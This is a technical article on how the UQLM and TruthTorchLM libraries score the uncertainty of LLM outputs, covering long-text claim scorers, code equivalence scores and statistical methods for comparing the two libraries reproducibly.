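UQLM has four families of long-text scorers, all of which CVS Health added in version 0.5.0 on 8 January 2026:

| Family | Class | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Unit against response | `LongTextUQ` | Each claim with the full text of every sample |
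| Matched units | `LongTextUQ` | Each claim with the best-matching claim in every sample |
| Questions per claim | `LongTextQA` | Several answers to a question about the claim with one another |
| Graph | `LongTextGraph` | Every distinct claim in the samples with every sample |

The first three can also score whole sentences instead of claims. The score for a unit s against m sampled responses is

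score(s) = (1/m) Σⱼ η(yⱼ, s)

where η measures how well sample yⱼ supports s. It can be the probability of entailment e, one minus the probability of contradiction c, or the "contrasted" ratio e / (e + c), which leaves out the neutral label. A matched-unit scorer splits the samples too, and replaces η(yⱼ, s) with the highest η between s and any unit in sample j.

### One answer with two claims

Suppose a user asks about sotorasib, and the model replies that it targets KRAS G12C and received US approval in 2020. The target is right, but approval came in 2021. Five further samples give these facts:

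| Sample | Target | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | G12C | 2021 |
| 2 | G12C | 2020 |
| 3 | G12C | Not mentioned |
| 4 | G12C | Not mentioned |
| 5 | G12D | 2021 |

If the NLI model labels every pair correctly and with near certainty, UQLM's scores are:

| Scorer | Target claim | Approval claim | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit against response, entailment | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Unit against response, contrasted entailment | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
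| Unit against response, non-contradiction | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Matched units, entailment | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Matched units, non-contradiction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Graph, closeness centrality | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

The first three rows differ because samples 3 and 4 don't mention approval. Each of these samples scores 0 for entailment and 1 for non-contradiction. The contrasted ratio is 0.5 if the two tiny probabilities are equal, but in practice it could take almost any value.

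Matched non-contradiction doesn't work here because it takes the best score in each sample. A claim about the drug's target never contradicts a claim about its approval date, so any sample with an unrelated claim gets a score of 1.

The graph scorer links each sample to every claim it entails. The samples contain four distinct claims, two about the target and two about the year. Closeness centrality measures how few links separate a claim from everything else:

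closeness = (m + 2(n − 1)) / (sum of distances)

Here n is the number of distinct claims, so the numerator is 11. The G12C claim is one link from four of the samples, and its distances add up to 15. The 2020 claim is one link from a single sample, and its distances add up to 27.

For the questions-per-claim family, UQLM might generate the question "In what year did sotorasib receive US approval?" By the study's formula, it then compares the answers with one another but not with the claim, so the false claim gets a perfect score if the model answers "2021" every time. TruthTorchLM's `AnswerClaimEntailment` should score the same claim near 0, because none of those answers entails it.

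The result of TruthTorchLM's question-writing wrapper, `QuestionAnswerGeneration`, is harder to predict. Its settings include an NLI model and a maximum number of answer attempts, which suggests that it looks for an answer that matches the claim before applying the truth method. Yaldiz and colleagues don't explain on their package page what happens if no attempt produces a match. A user can find out by running the wrapper on a few claims known to be false.

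### Where the defaults enter

The UQLM settings in this table come mainly from CVS Health's *uqlm.scorers.longtext.LongTextUQ*. The TruthTorchLM settings come from the code examples on its package page and may not match its defaults.

| Setting | TruthTorchLM | UQLM |
|---|---|---|
| Model that splits the answer | GPT-4o-mini in the examples | None specified, so probably the answering model |
| Unit | Claims | Claims, with sentences as an option |
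| Questions per claim | 2 or 3 in the examples | 1 per claim and 2 per sentence in the study |
| Score for the whole answer | None; returns a score for each claim | Average of the claims, with the minimum as an option |

The splitting prompt also affects the average. UQLM's default prompt includes a worked example that splits one sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into eight claims. Three of the claims are that Collins was the Command Module Pilot, that he held this role on Apollo 11, and that he held it on Apollo 11 in 1969. A wrong role would make all three false, but a wrong year would make only one false. Users can choose a different prompt since version 0.5.9, so two UQLM averages may weigh the same errors differently.

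Splitting responses into claims seems reliable. Two of the study's authors checked 410 claims from 15 responses and found one that misstated the response, 13 that needed context to make sense, and three omissions.

Long samples are a bigger risk. UQLM's 2,000-character limit for the NLI model also applies to them, according to CVS Health's *Long-Text Uncertainty Quantification*, so a claim that a sample supports only in its final paragraph may look unsupported. The study's texts were too short for this to matter much, but it could badly affect a report of several pages.

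### Grading with Google or Wikipedia

TruthTorchLM evaluates its claim scores with SAFE, an algorithm in which a language model searches Google for evidence about each claim and labels the claim supported, unsupported or irrelevant. The example on the package page uses GPT-4o-mini with up to five steps per claim and requires an account with Serper, a paid search service.

UQLM follows the FactScore procedure, which gives a language model the subject's Wikipedia article and asks whether the article supports the claim. The prompt tells the model to ignore its own knowledge and to answer "no" if the article doesn't contain the information. A true fact that appears only in a newspaper could therefore pass SAFE and fail FactScore. SAFE, however, may pass a false claim because its search found a different person with the same name. FactScore grades are also easier to reproduce, because a saved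 article stays the same while Google's results change over time.

CVS Health's researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader and had GPT-4o regrade samples of 400 units. The two agreed on 89% to 92% of claims but only 82% to 85% of sentences, probably because one sentence can contain both true and false claims. This check doesn't show how often both models were wrong.

The grading method could change which scorer looks best. Verbalized confidence ranked first in TruthTorchLM's own evaluation on biographies, with an AUROC of 0.717 for GPT-4o-mini. In CVS Health's study, it reached 0.66 for the same model, while claim entailment reached 0.77. The prompts and sets of claims also differed, so the grading method may not explain the different results.

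### Results of the long-form study

The study used 500 biography prompts and 400 prompts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each of the five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) wrote an original response and ten samples for each prompt. The table gives the range across models of the best AUROC in each family:

| Family | Biographies | Science and geography |
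|---|---|---|
| Claim against response | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Graph of claims | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Questions per claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Sentence against response | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Matched sentences | 0.62–0.70 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Questions per sentence | 0.65–0.69 | 0.55–0.63 |

Plain entailment between claim and response was never more than 0.01 below the best scorer. The graph family's tiny lead on biographies may come from having more variants to pick from. The researchers recommend claim entailment as the default, and its smaller number of model calls supports that choice. With 25 claims and ten samples, it needs 11 extra calls, compared with 31 for the graph method and 176 for asking questions about each claim (one question per claim, answered six times). The question-based family was also the worst at finding false claims.

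The researchers blame the questions. There is no good question for the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor", because "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers and "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" gives the answer away. This explanation is convincing, but it may also matter that UQLM doesn't compare the answers with the claim.

Matched sentences with non-contradiction scored 0.48 to 0.50 on science and geography, as the worked example would predict. A bug may also have affected the result. CVS Health fixed the non-contradiction calculation for long-form scorers in version 0.5.8, released on 30 March 2026, but did not describe the error. The paper dates from February, so its non-contradiction figures may come from the faulty code. Long-form non-contradiction scores from versions 0.5.0 to 0.5.7 are worth recomputing.

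Averaging claim scores can help rank whole biographies. The average entailment score correlated at 0.56 to 0.73 with the share of a biography's claims that were correct, compared with 0.31 to 0.47 for ordinary semantic entropy. BERTScore on the full text did nearly as well, at 0.54 to 0.67. On the science and geography prompts, the correlation for the average entailment score ranged from 0.50 with GPT-4o-mini to 0.09 with Llama 4 Maverick, so the default average isn't a dependable score for an entire answer. Replacing the average with the minimum claim score lowered the correlations by 0.10 to 0.17 on average.

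Raw claim scores can also be misleading. PageRank, one of the graph scores, divides a total of 1 among all the claims and samples, so each claim gets a tiny score even if every sample supports it. With a threshold of 0.5, UQLM would reject nearly every claim.

The researchers report that a threshold tuned on one set of prompts works well on the other, but their evidence is weak. For Llama 4 Maverick's biographies, the F1 for claim entailment was 0.840 with a threshold tuned on biographies and 0.812 with one tuned on science and geography. About 69% of the biography claims were right, so accepting every claim would have given an F1 of 0.81, about the same as the second threshold.

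Five samples were enough for claim entailment, since more added less than 0.01 to AUROC. Newer methods aim to reduce the computation needed to split text into claims. In *AGSC*, Luo (2026) uses the NLI model's neutral label to tell irrelevant text from uncertain text, and reports about 60% less inference time than splitting everything into claims. Bouchard and Chauhan don't list this method among UQLM's long-text scorers.

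### Deleting doubtful claims

UQLM can remove claims that score below a threshold and have a language model rewrite the answer from those that remain. This option, which CVS Health calls response refinement, is off by default and works only with claims. In the sotorasib example, a threshold of 0.5 on entailment would delete the false approval date and keep the target, raising the average score from 0.50 to 0.80. The same threshold on non-contradiction would keep the date, which scored 0.60.

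In the study, keeping the higher-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biography claims raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. An average biography had about 16 true claims and 6 false ones. Refinement would leave roughly 10 true and 1 false, removing slightly more true claims than false ones. This trade-off could be worthwhile for a medical summary but would make a poor encyclopaedia article. The 90% figure also appears to cover the retained claims rather than the rewritten text, in which case it would miss any errors that rewriting introduces.

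Readers may trust the shorter answer too much because UQLM has removed the doubtful claims. UQLM also returns the original response, each claim's score and whether it removed the claim, so an application could highlight doubtful claims instead of deleting them.

### Generated code

Comparing programs requires a different test. Two functions can share almost no text and always return the same result, while changing `<` to `<=` can break a program that otherwise looks identical. The usual NLI model can't reliably tell whether two programs behave the same way. In *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), it put the original response and all ten samples in one cluster for more than 80% of the Python and SQL prompts. With only one cluster, semantic entropy indicates full confidence whether or not the code works.

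UQLM's `CodeGenUQ` class, added in version 0.6.0 on 28 May 2026, asks a language model whether two programs would produce the same outputs for all valid inputs. If so, they are functionally equivalent. The judge only reads the programs and doesn't run them. UQLM calculates three scores from its verdicts. Suppose there are five samples, and three are equivalent to the original program:

| Score | How UQLM calculates it | Other two samples equivalent to each other | Other two samples different |
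|---|---|---|---|
| Functional equivalence rate | Share of samples equivalent to the original | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Functional entropy, as confidence | 1 − entropy / ln 6 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Functional sets confidence | (6 − number of clusters) / 5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The equivalence rate depends only on the original program, while the other two also depend on whether the remaining samples agree with one another.

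Bouchard and colleagues tested these scores on 1,055 Python problems, 386 Java problems and 270 SQL problems. Five models, all from OpenAI or Google, wrote an original program and ten samples at a temperature of 1. Python and Java programs counted as correct if they passed every unit test, and SQL queries if they returned the same output as a reference query. These are the AUROC ranges across the five models:

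| Scorer | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional entropy | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |
| Semantic entropy with an NLI model | About 0.5, except 0.74 for one model | 0.48–0.56 | 0.47–0.58 |
| CodeBLEU (similarity of text and structure) | 0.74–0.81 | 0.66–0.69 | – |
| Minimum top-K token negentropy | 0.77–0.80 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.62–0.71 |
| P(True) | 0.75–0.83 | 0.53–0.69 | 0.65–0.82 |

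At least one functional equivalence score ranked first in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language. The evidence is strong for Python, where one of these scores led for all five models. It is much weaker for Java, where two of the three wins were by less than 0.005, while the standard error of a score from 386 problems is about 0.03. The best SQL result, 0.84, was for GPT-4o-mini, which got only 21% of the queries right. Bouchard and colleagues sensibly advise choosing a better model in such cases rather than filtering a bad one's output.

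Weighting the clusters by token probability did not help. For GPT-4o's SQL queries, it lowered the AUROC of functional entropy from 0.775 to 0.624.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rarely grouped programs that behaved differently. When the researchers ran the code, all the programs gave matching results in 93% to 97% of clusters with more than one program. This test was weaker for SQL, where it checked only whether the queries all passed or all failed. The judge more often separated equivalent programs, an error that affected 10% to 18% of Python responses and possibly as many as 45% of correct SQL responses. This error makes the model that wrote the code look less certain than it is. Replacing the judge with GPT-4o-mini lowered AUROC by up to 0.065.

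Judging the samples costs much less than generating them. For GPT-4o on Python, generating ten samples cost about 3.6 cents per problem, and the judge's comparisons cost 0.2 to 1 cent. Five samples usually gave an AUROC within 0.02 of that for ten. Five samples require five comparisons for the equivalence rate and at most 15 for functional entropy.

Bouchard and colleagues prefer running the code when good tests and a safe environment are available. Tests can catch errors that the functional scores miss, such as the same misunderstanding of the task in every sample. The functional scores are more useful when a program needs a private database or has missing dependencies.

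According to CVS Health, `CodeGenUQ` computes the functional equivalence rate and cosine similarity by default. Cosine similarity scored below the equivalence rate for all five models on Python, so functional entropy, which can reuse the same samples, would probably be a better second score.

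## Testing two libraries on the same answers

No published study appears to have run TruthTorchLM and UQLM on the same set of answers. Yaldiz and colleagues compare only the features of TruthTorchLM and LM-Polygraph. The best way to find out why TruthTorchLM and UQLM give different values for semantic entropy is to save one set of answers and score it with both libraries. If the scores still differ, the cause is in the scoring. If they agree, the original difference came from the answers, which means the model, the prompt or the sampling settings caused it.

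In their work on semantic entropy, Ciosek and colleagues saved the generated responses so they could try several formulas on the same answers. Generating the responses took over a week on one data-centre GPU, but computing the entropies took about 12 minutes on an ordinary processor. For Llama 2 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, five samples per question gave an AUROC of 0.756 with a formula that counts the answers in each cluster and 0.711 with one that weights clusters by probability.

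### What to save

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, including the system prompt | Some comparisons include the question |
| Original response and samples, unedited and in order | Clusters can depend on the order of the answers |
| Token IDs | A tokenizer may split the same text differently the second time |
| Probability of every generated token, including the one that ends the response | Token-probability scores use them |
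| Reference answer and one grade for the original response | Both libraries need the same labels |

It is easy to leave out the ending token when computing an answer's probability. Suppose a model starts its answer with "Paris" 90% of the time, then either stops or adds ", France", each with a probability of 0.5. The two answers have a probability of 0.45 each. If the software leaves out the probability of stopping, "Paris" gets 0.9 and the total rises to 1.35. Ciosek and colleagues found this bug in Farquhar and colleagues' code. They also found that the code occasionally put two identical strings in different clusters, because the NLI model failed to recognise them as equivalent. Users can quickly check for such bugs by testing that identical strings share a cluster and that the whole-answer probabilities of distinct responses never add up to more than 1.

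A good test set includes multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers, which test only the formula, and questions with full-sentence answers, which also test the clustering. Fifty questions are often enough to find a difference in the code, but not to decide which library detects errors better.

### Giving each library the saved answers

UQLM can score existing answers directly. According to CVS Health, the `score` method of `BlackBoxUQ` needs only the responses and samples. The `score` method of `SemanticEntropy` also takes the prompts and the log-probabilities, in the format LangChain returns. The call in CVS Health's tutorial passes only the text, so a user who wants the token-probability version has to add the log-probabilities. The user also needs to set `use_best=False` so that UQLM keeps the responses they have already graded.

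TruthTorchLM is harder to test this way. A truth method's `forward` function receives the tokens of an existing response, so it should be able to score a saved original answer. But Yaldiz and colleagues document no argument for saved samples, and every call in their package examples generates new answers. The code may have undocumented options, so the first step is to read `forward` in the installed `SemanticEntropy` class to see where it gets its samples.

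If the class doesn't accept saved samples, the easiest solution is to generate the answers with TruthTorchLM, save them and pass them to UQLM. TruthTorchLM's generation function can return details from each method along with the score. If these details include the sampled texts, UQLM's consistency scorers need no other input.

The user can also write a subclass of `SemanticEntropy` that replaces the sampling step and keeps the clustering and formula. For an API-only model, a small local service could imitate the provider and return the saved answers and their log-probabilities. Writing a new truth method that computes semantic entropy from a file would be simpler, but it would test the user's code instead of TruthTorchLM's.

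LM-Polygraph is better suited to saved answers. In its source code, one component produces the sampled texts, tokens and probabilities, and separate estimators turn them into scores.

### Comparing scores question by question

Before computing AUROC, the user should match the two sets of scores by question ID, make sure higher values mean more confidence in both, and plot one set against the other. The TruthTorchLM scores should be the raw truth values.

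| Result | Likely cause | Effect on AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Same ranking, different values | Logarithm base, divisor or another rescaling | None |
| Different ranking, same clusters | Cluster weights, repeated answers or the original response | Possible |
| Different clusters | NLI model, its input or the clustering rule | Possible |
| Same scores, different AUROC | Grades, missing questions or the handling of ties | Already visible |

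If the ranking is the same, all the points lie on one rising curve, and only the thresholds need converting.

UQLM's results table doesn't list the clusters, but their sizes can often be worked out from the count-based entropy. With six answers, every possible split has a different entropy, so a value of 0.451 means five answers in one cluster and one in another. With eight answers this can fail, because four clusters of two have the same entropy as one cluster of four plus four single answers. The user can then run the clustering class by itself to see the clusters. If the two libraries' clusters differ, comparing the labels their NLI models give to a few pairs of answers should show why.

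Rounding errors can also create false differences in AUROC. Two libraries may add the same three entropy terms in a different order and get results that differ in the last digit. AUROC then treats two tied answers as ranked correctly or incorrectly. An early version of UQLM gave some ensemble scores of 1.00000002, according to Ecosyste.ms' copy of the release notes. Rounding entropies to six decimals before computing AUROC avoids the problem. Whole-answer probabilities can be much smaller than 0.000001, so it is safer to compare their logarithms.

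### Changing one setting at a time

Once the scores differ, the user should work through the scoring pipeline in order:

1. Give both libraries the same text, with the same clean-up and length limit.
2. Use the same NLI model, and either include the question in both or leave it out of both.
3. Match the clustering rule.
4. Match the cluster weights, including length normalisation.
5. Match the rest of the formula, including whether the original response counts.
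6. Apply the same grades and the same AUROC function.

After each change, the user scores all the questions again. This order saves work because comparing formulas is of little use while the libraries apply them to different clusters.

CVS Health's question with an original answer of E and ten samples, six E and four A, shows how this works. UQLM gives an entropy of 0.655. Suppose a second, hypothetical library gives 0.971:

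| Change | UQLM | Second library |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.655 | 0.971 |
| Convert the second library's score from base-2 to natural logarithms | 0.655 | 0.673 |
| Leave the original response out of UQLM's count | 0.673 | 0.673 |

UQLM has no documented setting for the last change, but the user can pass the first sample as the "response" and the other nine as the samples, so that UQLM clusters only the ten samples. Most of the gap came from the harmless change of logarithm, and the rest came from including the original response in the clustering.

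The scores should match on every question before the user stops looking for differences between the libraries, because two differences can cancel out on a single question. Some settings also matter only in combination with others. For instance, length normalisation has no effect while a library weights clusters by the number of answers in each.

If the libraries agree on the saved answers from the start, the user should check generation instead, by saving a second set of answers with one sampling setting changed, such as temperature, and scoring both sets with the same library. A third set, generated with the original settings, shows how much the scores vary by chance. Without it, the user could attribute a chance difference to the changed setting.

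### Whether a gap in AUROC is more than noise

Claiming that one library detects errors better than another requires a statistical test, because the claim extends to questions outside the test set. A test is unnecessary for reporting how their scores differ on the same saved answers, since running the code again should give the same difference.

The usual tool is a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw as many questions as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
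2. Compute both libraries' AUROCs on the drawn questions and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences as a 95% interval.

The test is paired because each draw uses the same questions for both libraries. If a draw contains unusually hard questions, both AUROCs tend to fall, and much of the effect cancels out in the difference between them. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap ignores this pairing.

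Suppose two libraries score the same 200 answers, 140 right and 60 wrong, and one has an AUROC of 0.80 and the other 0.78. AUROC is calculated over 140 × 60 = 8,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so the gap of 0.02 amounts to 168 pairs. Moving a single wrong answer from the highest score to the lowest changes 140 pairs, so one question could account for almost the entire gap.

The width of the interval depends on how closely the two AUROCs rise and fall together. These intervals use a standard approximation:

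| Correlation between the two AUROCs | Approximate 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|
| 0 (separate sets of questions) | −0.07 to 0.11 |
| 0.8 | −0.02 to 0.06 |
| 0.98 | 0.01 to 0.03 |

If the correlation is 0.8, the second library could easily be the better one. The test would need about 800 questions for the interval around an observed gap of 0.02 to exclude zero, and about 1,600 to have a good chance of detecting a true gap of that size. With 1,000 questions, as in Yaldiz and colleagues' evaluation, the interval would extend about 0.018 on either side of the observed gap.

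Small gaps can still be real. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026), a study of flaws in microscope images, found an F1 gain of 0.016 with a paired interval of 0.004 to 0.034. Retraining the model with a different random seed gave a gain of 0.019, which makes the result more convincing.

A confidence interval covers only the variation that the researcher resamples. Ciosek and colleagues report an uncertainty of 0.000 for plain token probability and P(True), probably because they resampled the responses rather than the questions. Their error bars therefore understate how much the results could change on new questions. A bootstrap over questions leaves out differences between training runs. *BEACON* reports an AUROC of 0.794 for one seed, with an interval of 0.763 to 0.825, while its AUROC across five seeds ranged from 0.794 to 0.825.

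A bootstrap should keep related questions together, or it will treat their answers as independent and make the interval too narrow. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) reanalysed 11,019 saved answers and 35 uncertainty scores released by LM-Polygraph's developers. One of the four datasets, CoQA, asks several questions about each story, so the study put all of a story's questions in the same half when it split the data. A bootstrap on CoQA should likewise draw whole stories.

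Their results are also a reason to report AUROC separately for each dataset. A pooled AUROC compares right answers on one task with wrong answers on another, so it changes if a method generally scores maths answers higher than trivia answers. In one half of the data, 238 pairs of methods had the same winner on all four tasks, but in 62 of those pairs the loser had the higher pooled AUROC for some mixture of the tasks. Under the original grades, 55 of these reversals also appeared in the other half. Only 13 did so under all three ways of grading that Movahhedrad and colleagues tried, so it makes sense to repeat any close comparison with a second grader.

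### What a report must state

Publishing the code doesn't guarantee that others can reproduce a result. In *ReproBridge* (2026), AI agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 reproduced 72.1% of 1,029 results from researchers' released code and 91.8% from versions refined for reproducibility. With the released code, the agents matched 805 of the published numbers, but an automated auditor rejected 63 of these as invalid.

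Saved answers let others test a different library without running the model again. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) releases its judges' outputs with a fingerprint of the model weights, the random seed and the context length. But it withholds the prompts and responses, partly because they contain false claims about real institutions. So others can recompute its averages but can't use another NLI model to compare the answers' meanings.

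For someone else to reproduce an AUROC, a report should state:

- **Library:** the exact version, and the commit if the user installed it from source. Version 0.1.19 of TruthTorchLM corresponds to commit b433074. The version matters for UQLM because release 0.5.8, for example, corrected the range of its score based on the number of clusters, according to CVS Health's *Releases*.
- **Model:** the dated snapshot and dates of the calls for an API-only model, or the weights' revision, numerical precision and serving program for an open-weight one.
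- **Questions:** the dataset version, question IDs, any exclusions and the share of answers that were right.
- **Prompts:** the full system prompt, question template and any example answers.
- **Generation:** the temperature, top-p, top-k, length limit, reasoning effort and seed, separately for the original response and the samples, plus the number of samples.
- **Token probabilities:** whether they include the ending token, and how many answers lacked them.
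- **Comparison:** the NLI or embedding model, the text it received, the clustering rule and any length limit.
- **Formula:** the cluster weights, length normalisation and divisor, and whether the original response counts.
- **Trained parts:** the training questions and labels, and the ensemble weights. UQLM can save an ensemble's components and weights with `save_config`.
- **Grading:** the grader's version, prompt and settings, how well it agrees with human labels, and whether it graded the original response or a replacement.
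- **Result:** the AUROC for each dataset, the paired interval for any claimed difference, and what the bootstrap resampled.
- **Data:** where others can download the saved answers, token probabilities, grades and scores for each question.
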